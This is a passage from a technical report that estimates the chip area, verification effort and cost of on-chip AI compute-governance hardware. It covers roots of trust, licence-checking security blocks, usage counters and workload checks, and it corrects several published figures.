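The sales lost during a respin may be worth far more than the new mask set. OpenTitan took three months to go from tape-out to validated silicon, and a repeat run would also need time for diagnosis and redesign. A leading accelerator is far larger and more complex, so it would probably take longer. Foster warns that one respin at an advanced node can wipe out an entire product cycle.

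A separate chiplet or board component carries the least risk of this kind. It has its own masks, possibly on an older and cheaper node, and its designers can test it before the accelerator is ready. If it has a fault, they can replace it without changing the accelerator's masks. However, it is less secure, because an attacker can more easily disconnect it or tamper with its signals.

Placing the block on the main die, away from the compute logic, makes it harder to remove but means it shares the accelerator's masks. Chipmakers sometimes sell chips with a faulty feature switched off, but doing that here would leave the chips without a working governance block. A permanent override for such cases would also give attackers an obvious target.

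The risk of failed first silicon is highest for an interlock on the data path or for thousands of security blocks spread across the compute logic. The accelerator depends on these circuits for its normal work, so a serious fault can make the whole chip unusable. Because the security blocks are designed to be hard for an attacker to disable, a faulty one is also hard for the manufacturer to work around. Petrie also expects that the blocks could complicate the physical design. Placing them where signals have time to spare helps with speed, but the surrounding logic must still be retested.

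### Adding verification to a 10 to 40 person-year block

The published governance estimates do not give a separate cost for this work. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years may include testing, and Petrie does not estimate the engineering effort for his security blocks. He recommends putting several independently designed versions of these blocks on each chip, so that one flaw cannot defeat them all. Extra versions need little silicon, but engineers would have to verify each one.

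Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 to 40 person-years may or may not include verification. The table shows this reference's own totals if that estimate covers only design, using the survey figures above and the same illustrative $400,000 per person-year as before.

| Assumption | Calculation | Total person-years | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate already includes verification | No change | 10–40 | $4–16 million |
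| Verification takes half of all effort | 10 ÷ 0.5 to 40 ÷ 0.5 | 20–80 | $8–32 million |
| Verification takes 60–70% | 10 ÷ 0.4 to 40 ÷ 0.3 | 25–133 | $10–53 million |
| One verification engineer per designer | 10 ÷ 0.255 to 40 ÷ 0.255 | 39–157 | $16–63 million |
| Five verification engineers per designer | 10 ÷ 0.085 to 40 ÷ 0.085 | 118–471 | $47–188 million |

The last two rows count only the 51% of their time that designers spend on design. A team of one designer and one verification engineer therefore does 0.51 ÷ 2 = 0.255 person-years of design per person-year of total work. With five verification engineers per designer, the figure is 0.51 ÷ 6 = 0.085.

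The most reasonable range for a mostly new guarantee processor is 25 to 133 person-years. The five-to-one ratio describes peak staffing on some processor projects and probably overstates the work on a block that starts from OpenTitan. A team that reused most of OpenTitan unchanged might need about 10 to 40 or 20 to 80 person-years, as in the lower rows of the original estimate.

Replacing 10–40 person-years with 25–133 raises the total for the flexHEG roadmap from 42–92 person-years to 57–185. At $400,000 per person-year, the upper end would cost $74 million in staff, leaving $26 million of the largest proposed budget of $100 million. A single mask set at a leading node could use up the remainder, so an outside team would probably have to prototype on an older node.

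The added verification would cost a chipmaker $6 million to $37 million, the difference between the table's 60–70% row and its first row. Adding $0.9 million to $7.8 million for the risk of a respin brings the total to about $7 million to $45 million. That is about $7 to $45 per chip over a million chips, or $350 to $2,250 per chip over 20,000. These estimates exclude certification and the cost of a late launch.

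## How much silicon does a secure processor take?

The best data on the size of governance hardware are for roots of trust, because two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish complete designs. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate chip, while Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded in 2022, is built into other chips. On a 5 nm node, either would probably take between 0.1 and 1 mm², compared with 814 mm² for the H100's main die.

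### What takes up the space in OpenTitan

OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) put Earl Grey at 4,108,000 gate equivalents. Synthesis software, which turns design code into gates, calculated this size, so it is not a measurement of finished silicon. Logic makes up 2,270,000 of the total. The other 1,838,000 are macros, ready-made units such as memories and connection pads, whose area the software converts into gate equivalents.

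| Part of Earl Grey | Gate equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory and its controller | 743,000 | 18% |
| Connection pads | 551,000 | 13% |
| Fuse memory and its controller | 403,000 | 10% |
| Big-number accelerator (for signatures) | 368,000 | 9% |
| Hashing block (KMAC) | 348,000 | 8% |
| Two Ibex processor cores | 264,000 | 6% |
| Random-number generation (own sum) | 260,000 | 6% |
| AES encryption and SHA-2 hashing (own sum) | 184,000 | 4% |
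| Everything else | 988,000 | 24% |

The processor cores are a small part of the chip. The circuits for cryptography and random numbers take more than four times as much space as the cores, and the main memory takes almost three times as much. Security also makes the memory bigger, because OpenTitan scrambles both data and addresses, as *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes, and stores extra bits that reveal errors.

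For comparison, *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) reports about 2 million gate equivalents for Iguana, an academic chip design that can run Linux. Earl Grey is fairly large for a chip that mostly protects keys. It would be smaller inside an accelerator, which already has its own pads. Earl Grey also uses about 336,000 gate equivalents of logic (own sum) for USB, serial ports and other outside connections, few of which an accelerator would need.

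On the other hand, the total seems to leave out the flash memory that holds Earl Grey's firmware, since the results list a flash controller with no memory attached. The total also changes with the design. Seven weeks earlier, OpenTitan reported 4,407,000 gate equivalents for the chip, 7% more, and the hashing block accounted for much of the difference.

### Caliptra and post-quantum signatures

Caliptra is built into a host chip and has no pads of its own. The Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) gives 1,640,145 gates for the complete subsystem. About 62% of them are in cryptographic accelerators and the circuits that store and move keys. The rest are in the processor cores, the connections to the host chip, and the circuits that recover damaged firmware.

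That count covers only logic. CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that maintains Caliptra, requires the host chip's designers to supply the memories outside the subsystem and choose several of their sizes (*Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification*, 2025). Slides on the first version of Caliptra from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, list 128 KB each for instructions, data and a mailbox that passes requests from the rest of the chip, plus 32 KB of permanent memory for the start-up code.

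Much of Caliptra's cryptography is there because a large quantum computer could break the signatures most chips use now. The US will generally require quantum-resistant algorithms in new products for national security systems from January 2027 (Saarinen, 2025, *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*). At the highest security level of ML-DSA, the required signature standard, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, compared with 96 bytes each for P-384, a common elliptic-curve scheme.

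Caliptra does this work in a dedicated engine called Adam's Bridge. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives the 5 nm area of the version that supports only ML-DSA, and CHIPS Alliance also gives the area of a newer version that supports both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard.

| Version of Adam's Bridge at 5 nm | Logic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA, no side-channel protection | 0.0146 mm² | 0.0220 mm² | 0.0366 mm² |
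| ML-DSA, protected | 0.0921 mm² | 0.0220 mm² | 0.114 mm² |
| ML-DSA and ML-KEM, protected | 0.0860 mm² | 0.0236 mm² | 0.1096 mm² |

The protection multiplies the logic by about six. It consists mainly of masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that the power used to process one share reveals nothing about the secret. The circuit must then do its arithmetic on each share, and some steps also need fresh random numbers. Elliptic-curve signatures are much easier to protect. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two Microsoft engineers, report in *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection* that protecting Caliptra's P-384 block adds negligible area. They also put the whole of Adam's Bridge at about 3.4 times the size of that block.

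The silicon area this takes is already falling. The newer engine does more in less space, and its engineers saved area by removing conversions between different forms of masking. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) proposes a circuit for one arithmetic step. On a reprogrammable chip, it needs 87% fewer logic cells than Caliptra's version.

But fuller protection could push the area back up. Saarinen simulated the whole engine and found that it loads the secret key unmasked, which leaves a trace in its power use. He cautions that such a leak does not necessarily let an attacker recover the key. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a million measurements showed no simple leakage in the critical parts of the circuit. Both findings can be true because the engine masks only certain steps. Hiding the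 key from the moment it loads would mean masking more of them.

A governance block might not need an engine as large as Adam's Bridge, which can produce about 4,000 signatures a second. That is far more than a chip would need to renew a licence or report its condition once an hour. Saarinen says that other protected ML-DSA designs take only 10–30% as much area.

Reusing circuits can save space in OpenTitan. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* extends the existing big-number accelerator and connects it directly to the hashing block. The changes add less than 12% to the accelerator's cell count and less than 2% to the whole chip's, and make ML-KEM and ML-DSA six to nine times faster. lowRISC's *A Side-Channel Hardened Hardware-Accelerated Implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* takes a similar approach with masking, but assumes extra hardware to convert between masked forms.

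Whether the block signs or only checks signatures matters even more. Checking a signature involves no secret, so it needs no masking. In Adam's Bridge, the protection slows signing but leaves checking at 18,800 clock cycles. A block that only checks licences could therefore use the unprotected engine, at 0.0366 mm², or a smaller one without the signing circuits. The first production OpenTitan chips already check a different quantum-resistant signature, SLH-DSA, when they start up, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A root of trust or guarantee processor that signs its own statements would still need masking.

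A block that only checks signatures must still withstand faults. Saarinen found that Adam's Bridge returned 64 zero bytes when it rejected certain malformed signatures. The firmware was supposed to compare the result with the first 64 bytes of the signature, so a forgery that began with 64 zeros would have matched. Caliptra's developers had already added a check for zeros to the firmware, but Saarinen thinks an attacker could disturb the chip so that the processor skips this check. He could not test the attack because the firmware was unfinished.

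OpenTitan guards against this kind of disturbance by running two copies of its processor core in lockstep, which takes little extra silicon. The logic in Earl Grey's Ibex block, including both copies, totals 194,000 gate equivalents, so the second copy adds at most 97,000, or 2.4% of the chip.

### From gate equivalents to a share of the die

A design's area on any node is its number of gate equivalents times the area of one simple gate on that node. OpenTitan's results do not include the node, so the calculation below assumes 40 nm and a simple gate area of roughly 0.7 µm².

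The 5 nm figure comes from Adam's Bridge. Saarinen estimated from its area that the protected ML-DSA engine has about 3 million gate equivalents. Its logic takes 0.0921 mm² (92,100 µm²), or 92,100 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 0.031 µm² per gate. Logic would then shrink by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 23 between the two nodes.

Other parts shrink less. A memory cell holds its value less reliably as its transistors get smaller, because tiny differences between them matter more. Analogue circuits such as voltage sensors need fairly large transistors to be accurate. Fuses need enough current to burn, and pads have to be big enough for a physical connection.

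The table assumes that memory shrinks by a factor of 10 and that fuses do not shrink at all, which is pessimistic. It leaves out the pads because the block would use the accelerator's.

| Part of Earl Grey | Gate equivalents | Area at 40 nm | Shrinks by | Area at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2,270,000 | 1.59 mm² | 23 | 0.07 mm² |
| Memory | 1,004,000 | 0.70 mm² | 10 | 0.07 mm² |
| Fuses | 285,000 | 0.20 mm² | 1 | 0.20 mm² |
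| **Total without pads** | **3,558,000** | **2.49 mm²** | | **0.34 mm²** |

At 5 nm, unshrunk fuses would take more space than all the logic and memory together. If everything shrank as well as logic, the total would be only 3,558,000 × 0.031 µm² ≈ 0.11 mm². But wires need room too, so gates never fill a block completely. If the circuits fill 70% of the block, 0.34 mm² becomes 0.34 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.49 mm². As a share of the H100's die, the range is:

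- low: 0.11 ÷ 814 ≈ 0.014%
- high: 0.49 ÷ 814 ≈ 0.060%

The H100 uses a 4 nm node that is close to 5 nm in density, so a further conversion would change little.

Firmware storage could add more area. Earl Grey keeps its firmware in flash, which an accelerator's main die would probably lack. For Earl Grey 2, OpenTitan plans to replace the flash and fuses with resistive memory, which is better suited to recent nodes. Darjeeling, the version that OpenTitan designed to go inside larger chips, can run code from a large memory that it shares with the host. If the block instead needed 1 MB of its own ordinary memory, that would take about 0.39 mm² at the density of Adam's Bridge, which fits 57.38 KB into 0.0220 mm² (1,024 × 0.0220 ÷ 57.38 ≈ 0.39). The high estimate would then be about 0.88 mm², or 0.11% of the die.

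Caliptra's published gate count does not convert as neatly. At 0.031 µm² per gate, 1,640,145 gates would take 0.051 mm², which is less than the logic of Adam's Bridge alone. Microsoft probably counted individual cells, whatever their size, and many cells are several times larger than a simple gate. The areas give a better estimate (own calculation):

- **Main cryptography:** Adam's Bridge has 0.086 mm² of logic. The P-384 block adds about 0.086 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.025 mm², if the published ratio holds for logic. Together they take 0.111 mm².
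- **All logic:** if these two engines made up the entire 62% for cryptography and keys, the subsystem would have 0.111 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.18 mm² of logic. The true figure is higher, because other engines share that 62%.
- **Memory:** the first version's 416 KB would take 416 × 0.0220 ÷ 57.38 ≈ 0.16 mm², and Adam's Bridge has another 0.024 mm².
- **Total:** 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.024 ≈ 0.36 mm², or about 0.52 mm² with room for wires.

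A rougher industry figure is consistent with this. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer who said the block took "well under 1mm2" on a 7 nm-class node. Even one square millimetre would be 0.12% of the H100's die.

### Reusing the security processor already on the chip

Adding governance functions as firmware on an accelerator's existing control processors would take almost no extra silicon. CNAS claims that much of the necessary functionality already exists, and gives examples from other products. Apple's chips keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use a security module in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

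These products show that the functions work on a large scale, but not that they would withstand attacks by a government with a laboratory and thousands of chips to practise on.

One of the gaps that CNAS found in current AI chips is probably the lack of a way to stop the accelerator. The first version of Caliptra could only respond to requests from the host chip. CHIPS Alliance later added circuits that let it move data itself, but its main function is still to record and attest to the firmware that a chip loads. For Caliptra to enforce a licence, the chip's designers would have to connect it to something the accelerator cannot work without. This connection would need little area but would bring back much of the integration work.

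Petrie and Aarne also warn that reuse may make the firmware harder for outsiders to audit, since it would run on a proprietary chip rather than a dedicated guarantee processor. They suggest giving the governance functions their own blocks on the die, with an open-source design. Functions spread throughout the accelerator would be harder to audit or to move to another chip.

Caliptra could offer a compromise if accelerator makers adopt it for ordinary security, since the governance cost would then cover only the additions to it. Its developers publish the code, tests and coverage reports, and independent firms carry out formal verification. Auditors would still have to check each manufacturer's integration, because manufacturers supply the memories, replace some cells with their own and wire the block into the chip themselves.

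The loss of physical hardening is harder to repair. Common Criteria evaluators rate resistance to attack on a scale of one to five. According to Saarinen, one certification profile for roots of trust requires level three, with 35 person-days of vulnerability analysis, while the profiles for security chips and for secure subsystems inside larger chips require level five. Firmware cannot make up the difference, because it has only the physical protection of the processor it runs on.

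A new block could include stronger protection without taking much more space. If protection multiplied all of OpenTitan's logic by six, as it did for Adam's Bridge, the logic would grow from 0.07 to 0.42 mm². With the same memory, fuses and room for wires, the block would take (0.42 + 0.07 + 0.20) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.99 mm², still only 0.12% of the H100's die. Reusing an existing security processor would therefore save little silicon, so saving time is a stronger reason to do it.

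## How much silicon do usage counters and licence-checking blocks take?

Usage counters take up negligible area, even on a chip with hundreds of them. Petrie's security blocks are also small, but he considers putting 10,000 on each die, so any error in the estimated size of one block is multiplied 10,000 times. He estimates that the 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Using blocks that check signatures at today's usual key length would probably raise the total to between 1% and 2%.

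### Counting operations

A counter stores a binary number and adds to it each time it receives a signal that an operation has finished. It needs enough bits to avoid overflowing during the chip's life. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so a 64-bit counter, which reaches about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, would overflow after five hours. An 80-bit counter would last 38 years.

No published area figure for a governance counter seems to exist, so this is a rough estimate. Storing one bit takes about five gates and adding to it takes about five more (typical values, assumed here), so an 80-bit counter needs about 800 gates. At the 0.031 µm² per gate derived earlier for 5 nm, that is about 25 µm², or 25 millionths of a square millimetre.

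The H100's existing counters are of six kinds, with separate ones for its two types of link (NVLink to other accelerators and PCIe to the host computer). The full die has 144 processing units. If each unit had its own 80-bit counter of every kind, the total would be:

- 144 × 6 = 864 counters
- 864 × 25 µm² ≈ 0.022 mm², or about 0.031 mm² with room for wires
- 0.031 ÷ 814 ≈ 0.004% of the die

AI chips already contain most of the silicon needed for usage counters and licence checks. In the 2024 paper that Ansari cites, RAND suggests adding logic that caps a counter at a value set by a licence, which would take a comparison circuit no bigger than the counter. In a related RAND scheme, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on chips customers already own.

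### Protecting the count

Firmware can access the existing counters because engineers built them for debugging. A governance counter would need a separate copy that firmware can read but not change, a signature on each reading (which the chip's root of trust could supply), and a record that survives power loss.

Fuses could hold that record. If each fuse stood for one day's work at full speed, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, five years would take 5 × 365 = 1,825 fuses. The chip would have to burn each fuse before doing the work it stands for. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power shortly before each fuse was due, and the permanent total would never rise. Burning fuses first means that honest owners could lose up to a day's allowance at every restart. Having each fuse stand for less work would reduce that loss but require more fuses.

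A fuse memory as large as the one in OpenTitan would take 0.20 mm², or only 0.025% of the H100's die, even if it did not shrink at all from 40 nm. That is more than six times the area of all 864 counters. The expensive part of a trustworthy counter is the engineering needed to stop the owner from bypassing it.

### How a security block works

A security block counts usage and stops the logic it controls when the licensed allowance runs out. Petrie designed it as a dead man's switch, which stops the logic unless someone keeps renewing the allowance, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

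Each licence must match a random number, which prevents an owner from reusing a licence. Petrie suggests generating the number with a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies unpredictably. The oscillator can take as few as 70 transistors. The block's security doesn't depend on anything outside it, so the circuits that carry random numbers and licences need little security. One of the control processors already on Nvidia's chips could manage the traffic.

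The allowance counter has to be fairly wide. A block that controlled one operation per clock cycle at 1.7 GHz would use about 10¹⁵ units in a week, and counting that many takes 50 bits.

### The published estimate

Petrie's area estimate has three steps:

- 9,000 gates × 4 transistors = 36,000, rounded up to 40,000 transistors per block
- 40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

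Elsewhere in the paper he puts the result more cautiously at under 1%. The arithmetic is correct, and four transistors per gate is the standard conversion. The weak points are the 9,000-gate figure and the step from a share of transistors to a share of die area.

All 9,000 gates are for checking signatures. Rounding up leaves 4,000 transistors, or 1,000 gates, for the rest of the block, which Petrie considers simple. But a 50-bit allowance counter takes about 500 gates, and storing the random number takes another 128 × 5 = 640. Petrie also suggests redundant counters, so that an attacker could not defeat the block by editing one circuit, and a second counter adds 500 gates. With the oscillator and control logic, 2,000 gates is a more realistic estimate for the rest of the block.

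### What the cited circuit does

The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a 16-bit processor of 8,958 gate equivalents on a 130 nm node. The processor performs a point multiplication, the main calculation in elliptic-curve signatures, on a 163-bit curve in 285,000 clock cycles.

Petrie treats this as the size of a complete circuit for ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme. But checking an ECDSA signature takes two point multiplications, a hash of the message and further arithmetic on large numbers. The same two engineers, Wenger and Hutter, measured the difference in a companion paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011). They extended the processor to handle whole signatures on two kinds of curve,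 which use different arithmetic.

| Task | 191-bit binary-field curve | 192-bit prime-field curve |
|---|---|---|
| Point multiplication only | 9,301 gates | 11,579 gates |
| Creating signatures | 15,293 gates | 14,644 gates |
| Checking signatures | 16,618 gates | 15,747 gates |
| Clock cycles per check | 892,124 | 1,417,422 |

The binary-field version that checks signatures is 79% larger than one that only multiplies points. Memory takes up most of the space. In the prime-field version, program memory takes 48% of the gates and working data takes 26%, leaving about a quarter for the processor.

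With these figures in place of the original 9,000, the signature circuits in 10,000 blocks would still have under 1% of the H100's transistors (0.79% to 0.83%). But the curves are too small for secure licensing. The best known general attack on a 163-bit curve takes about 2⁸¹ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the 256-bit curves in common use. The engineers were designing for small, low-power devices, where a broken key might compromise one tag or card. Here a great many blocks would share the authority's public key, so anyone who worked out the matching private key could issue licences without touching the hardware. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a broken key to one batch.

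The circuit is slow but fast enough for licence checks, since a check of 1.4 million cycles takes 1.4 milliseconds at 1 GHz and a licence might last for days. The checks also use little energy. At 130 nm, each prime-field check used 57 microjoules, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.6 joules, less than an H100 uses in a millisecond at its 700-watt limit.

### A 256-bit block

No published source gives the size of a security block with a 256-bit curve, but it can be estimated from the prime-field design. The processor can stay the same, while working data grows in proportion to the curve's bit length, from 2,784 bits to about 3,712. The program might not grow at all, or it might grow by up to 78%, which is the increase in steps when multiplying in 16-bit pieces (16² for two 256-bit numbers, instead of 12² for two 192-bit numbers).

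The data memory's area is the hardest to estimate. At the density of the memories in Adam's Bridge, 3,712 bits would take about 174 µm². But very small memories are much less dense, because their control circuits take up space however few bits they store. The memory would take about 575 µm² if it were built from ordinary logic cells at five gates per bit. Wenger and Hutter warn that their area figures would change with a different type of memory.

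| Part of one block at 5 nm (own estimate) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, 4,066 gates | 126 µm² | 126 µm² |
| Program, 7,589–13,492 gates | 235 µm² | 418 µm² |
| Working data, 3,712 bits | 174 µm² | 575 µm² |
| Allowance, random number and control, 2,000 gates | 62 µm² | 62 µm² |
| **Circuits in one block** | **597 µm²** | **1,181 µm²** |
| With room for wires (÷ 0.7) | 853 µm² | 1,687 µm² |
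| 10,000 blocks | 8.5 mm² | 16.9 mm² |
| **Share of the H100's die** | **1.0%** | **2.1%** |

Petrie's 0.5% is a share of transistors, and it equals a share of area only if the blocks are as dense as the rest of the chip. The H100 averages about 98 million transistors per square millimetre (80 billion ÷ 814). Plain logic with room for wires comes to about 90 million, so Petrie's 400 million transistors would take 4.4 mm², or 0.54% of the die. The transistor share is therefore close to the area share for logic, but it understates the area if every block has its own tiny memory. In the high case, those memories take almost half of the circuit area.

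Commercial designs appear to be similar in size. DCD-SEMI's *ECDSA verify*, a product page for a ready-made block that handles 256-bit and 384-bit curves, lists 30,000 to 110,000 gates depending on configuration. Ten thousand copies would take about 1.6% of the die at 30,000 gates each and 6% at 110,000. The smallest version seems the natural choice, since even a slow check is fast enough.

Checking signatures very quickly would take a lot of silicon. *Low-Latency ECDSA Signature Verification* (Knezevic, Nikov and Rombouts, 2014) describes an engine for traffic-safety messages that checks 27,000 signatures a second. The paper gives its size as "1.034 kGE", where the dot separates thousands, so the engine has about a million gates. Ten thousand such engines would fill more than half of the H100.

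### The same figure in Ansari's taxonomy

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy of 20 governance mechanisms repeats Petrie's numbers under both on-chip metering and remote attestation. Ansari did not recalculate them or check the circuit behind them.

Ansari also criticises the layout because no single tamper-proof boundary protects the thousands of blocks spread across the die. Ansari therefore prefers an enclosed guarantee processor for high-security uses, and suggests adapted counters for domestic rules that cloud providers are willing to follow. Petrie relies on the number of blocks for protection instead of a boundary.

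### Blocks with a secret key

Petrie also wants some blocks to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The new standard post-quantum signatures need too much silicon for thousands of small blocks. The unprotected Adam's Bridge engine takes 0.0366 mm² at 5 nm, so 10,000 copies would cover 45% of an H100. Storing just one signature at the highest security level (4,627 bytes) would take about 1,700 µm² at the density of that engine's memory, as much as the high estimate for a complete elliptic-curve block.

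Petrie's alternative is a block that shares a secret 256-bit key with the authority and checks licences with AES, the standard encryption cipher. He writes that an AES core protected against side-channel attacks occupies 20 µm² at 40 nm, citing *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018).

Petrie's figure of 20 µm² cannot be right, because a simple gate at 40 nm takes roughly 0.7 µm², so that area would hold only about 29 gates. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues describe an AES core of 2,400 gate equivalents, the smallest they knew of, without protection against side channels. It would take about 1,700 µm² at 40 nm, or 84 times Petrie's figure. Zhang and colleagues report a protected core at least 55% smaller than the best earlier design with the same kind of protection. Compact protected cores have needed around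 6,000 gates, so a 55% cut would leave 2,700, or about 1,900 µm². Petrie may have got the units wrong, since 20,000 µm² would hold about 29,000 gates, a plausible size for a faster protected core.

A corrected sum for this type of block, using the larger figure of 6,000 gates, is:

- 6,000 gates for AES + 2,000 for the allowance, random number and control + 1,000 for the longer key = 9,000 gates
- 9,000 × 0.031 µm² ÷ 0.7 ≈ 400 µm² per block at 5 nm
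- 10,000 blocks ≈ 4.0 mm², or 0.5% of the H100's die

Petrie concludes that tens of thousands of these blocks would fit in less than 1% of a modern accelerator. With the corrected figures, at most about 20,000 would fit, not counting the memory that holds the keys. His conclusion still barely holds, because AES circuits are small and logic shrinks so much on a leading-edge node.

### One-time memory

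The keys would be stored in antifuses, tiny elements that a high voltage permanently turns into connections. Two of Petrie's other variants need far more antifuses. One of them avoids random numbers, whose quality is hard to verify. Instead, each block combines its own identity number with a count of the licences it has used, and writes one antifuse per licence. Daily licences for five years take about 2,000 bits.

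The other variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them, chosen by a random number. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would expose at most half the secret. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits. With a one-second delay per attempt, 2²⁵ guesses would take roughly a year.

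Petrie does not estimate how much area these antifuses would take, and the sources give no size for an antifuse on a leading node. But we can calculate how small each bit would have to be for the memory alone to take up no more than 1% of the H100's die, or 8.14 mm².

| Variant | Bits per block | Bits in 10,000 blocks | Largest area per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret AES key | 256 | 2.56 million | 3.2 µm² |
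| Count of used licences | 2,000 | 20 million | 0.41 µm² |
| No cryptography | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.08 µm² |

For comparison, ordinary memory in Adam's Bridge takes about 0.05 µm² per bit. Antifuses also need circuits that can handle the programming voltage, so the last row would be hard to achieve in thousands of separate small arrays. A chipmaker could use that variant for a few hundred blocks and cheaper ones for the rest. This fits Petrie's advice to mix designs.

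The programming voltage is also a security problem. Petrie suggests that several blocks share one voltage source, but concedes that an attacker might disable it. Without that voltage, a block cannot write its antifuses, so it cannot record that a licence has been used. The variant with no cryptography avoids this problem because the manufacturer programs it in a trusted facility.

### Wiring, timing and layout

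With 10,000 blocks, each renewal would send out 160 kB of random numbers (10,000 × 16 bytes) and bring back about 640 kB of replies if each carries a 64-byte signature. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kB, which is enough for fewer than 1,000 blocks. He acknowledges that even this could worry operators of data centres with no outside connection, who might suspect that the messages carry stolen data. The traffic on the chip is small and could share existing networks, but each block still needs a connection.

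A block also adds a step to the logic it controls, which has to check that the allowance is above zero before it acts. At 1.7 GHz, the check and the action together have to finish in about 0.6 nanoseconds. Petrie would put the blocks where there is time to spare, but those places may be away from the multiplication circuits that do most of an accelerator's work. That would make it harder to ensure that every useful workload passes through a block.

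Engineers could reduce the layout work by fitting about 10,000 ÷ 144 ≈ 70 blocks into one of the H100's identical processing units and reusing that layout for the rest. Petrie's security advice would add work, since he suggests several physical layouts and several cryptographic designs on each chip. He also suggests circuits that detect voltage glitches, which his gate count leaves out. These measures don't necessarily take much area, but they do take engineers' time, and Petrie acknowledges that integration would need significant work from the leading accelerator designers.

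### How many blocks are enough

The area depends directly on the number of blocks, and Petrie does not derive his figure of 10,000. He assumes 1,000 blocks per chip when he calculates the chance that a random number repeats. With 1,000 blocks, the elliptic-curve design would take only 0.1% to 0.2% of the die.

His security goal gives some idea of what the extra blocks would buy. He wants to stop unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips by an adversary such as a secret project with $1 billion. That adversary would have to disable more than half of the blocks on each chip, for example with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and rebuilds circuits. If each block took one edit (a simplification), the budget would allow:

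- 10,000 blocks per chip: 5,000 × 10,000 chips = 50 million edits, or $20 each
- 1,000 blocks per chip: 500 × 10,000 chips = 5 million edits, or $200 each

Either sum looks too small to pay for precise work on a chip whose features are finer than most such tools can resolve, so 1,000 blocks might be enough against this attacker. Extra blocks would not protect against a stolen signing key or a design flaw that all the blocks share.

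Petrie wants several blocks on every path that computes or moves data, which may set a higher minimum number of blocks than the attacker's budget does. A thousand blocks would give each processing unit about seven, leaving few to spare if each unit has more than two or three separate paths.

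## What does it cost to check workloads or encrypt a chip's data links?

A licence check handles a few hundred bytes every few days, so even a very slow circuit can do it. But a block that checks or encrypts the accelerator's work has to keep up with its data traffic. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 can move about 128 GB a second over PCIe, 900 GB a second over NVLink, and 3,000 GB a second to and from its memory. The size of the block depends on how much of that traffic it has to handle.

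### Redoing a sample of the work

To recheck a calculation, the guarantee processor would pick a random part of the result, read the inputs from memory, repeat the arithmetic and compare the two answers. Petrie and Aarne want it to keep pace with one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units, which takes about 0.52% of the chip's computing power (1 ÷ 192).

They do not convert this to an area. If the guarantee processor needed as much silicon per operation as the accelerator, it would take 1/192 of the die, or 814 ÷ 192 ≈ 4.2 mm² on an H100. That is almost nine times the high estimate for a root of trust without extra hardening (0.49 mm²). The 4.2 mm² includes a share of the accelerator's memory controllers and links, so the arithmetic circuits alone would be smaller.

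A simple processor core could not do this work. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. 1/192 of that is about 10¹³, or roughly 6,100 operations per clock cycle at 1.7 GHz, while a small core like OpenTitan's Ibex does about one per cycle. The guarantee processor would therefore need its own array of multipliers, much like a small accelerator.

The computing power the checking processor needs depends on how much cheating it must catch. Suppose an owner falsifies the share of some operations done by one of 192 units, and the processor rechecks one randomly chosen unit's share of every operation. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 false results is 1 − (191/192)^1,000 ≈ 99.5%. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator runs about ten large operations a second, so 1,000 operations would take less than two minutes. A processor with a tenth of the computing power would need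 about 17 minutes for the same odds, and could fit in about 0.4 mm². An owner who secretly ran a completely different calculation would be easier to catch, because almost any part of the result would be wrong.

Reading the inputs may be harder than redoing the arithmetic. To recompute one row of a matrix product, the processor needs one row of the first matrix but all of the second, so it might have to read far more than 1/192 of the data. It must also read the inputs before the accelerator overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could leave security holes or slow the developer's work.

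Logs also need storage. At Petrie and Aarne's rough figure of 10 KB a second per accelerator, three months of logs would come to about 78 GB, which needs a separate storage chip. One of their rule checks also keeps a tally of operations for every accelerator that has contributed data, which takes about 30 MB for a million accelerators. At the 0.39 mm² per megabyte derived earlier, storing the tally on the die would take about 12 mm², almost three times the area of the processor itself, so a designer would probably keep it encrypted in the accelerator's main memory.

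### The published estimate for encryption

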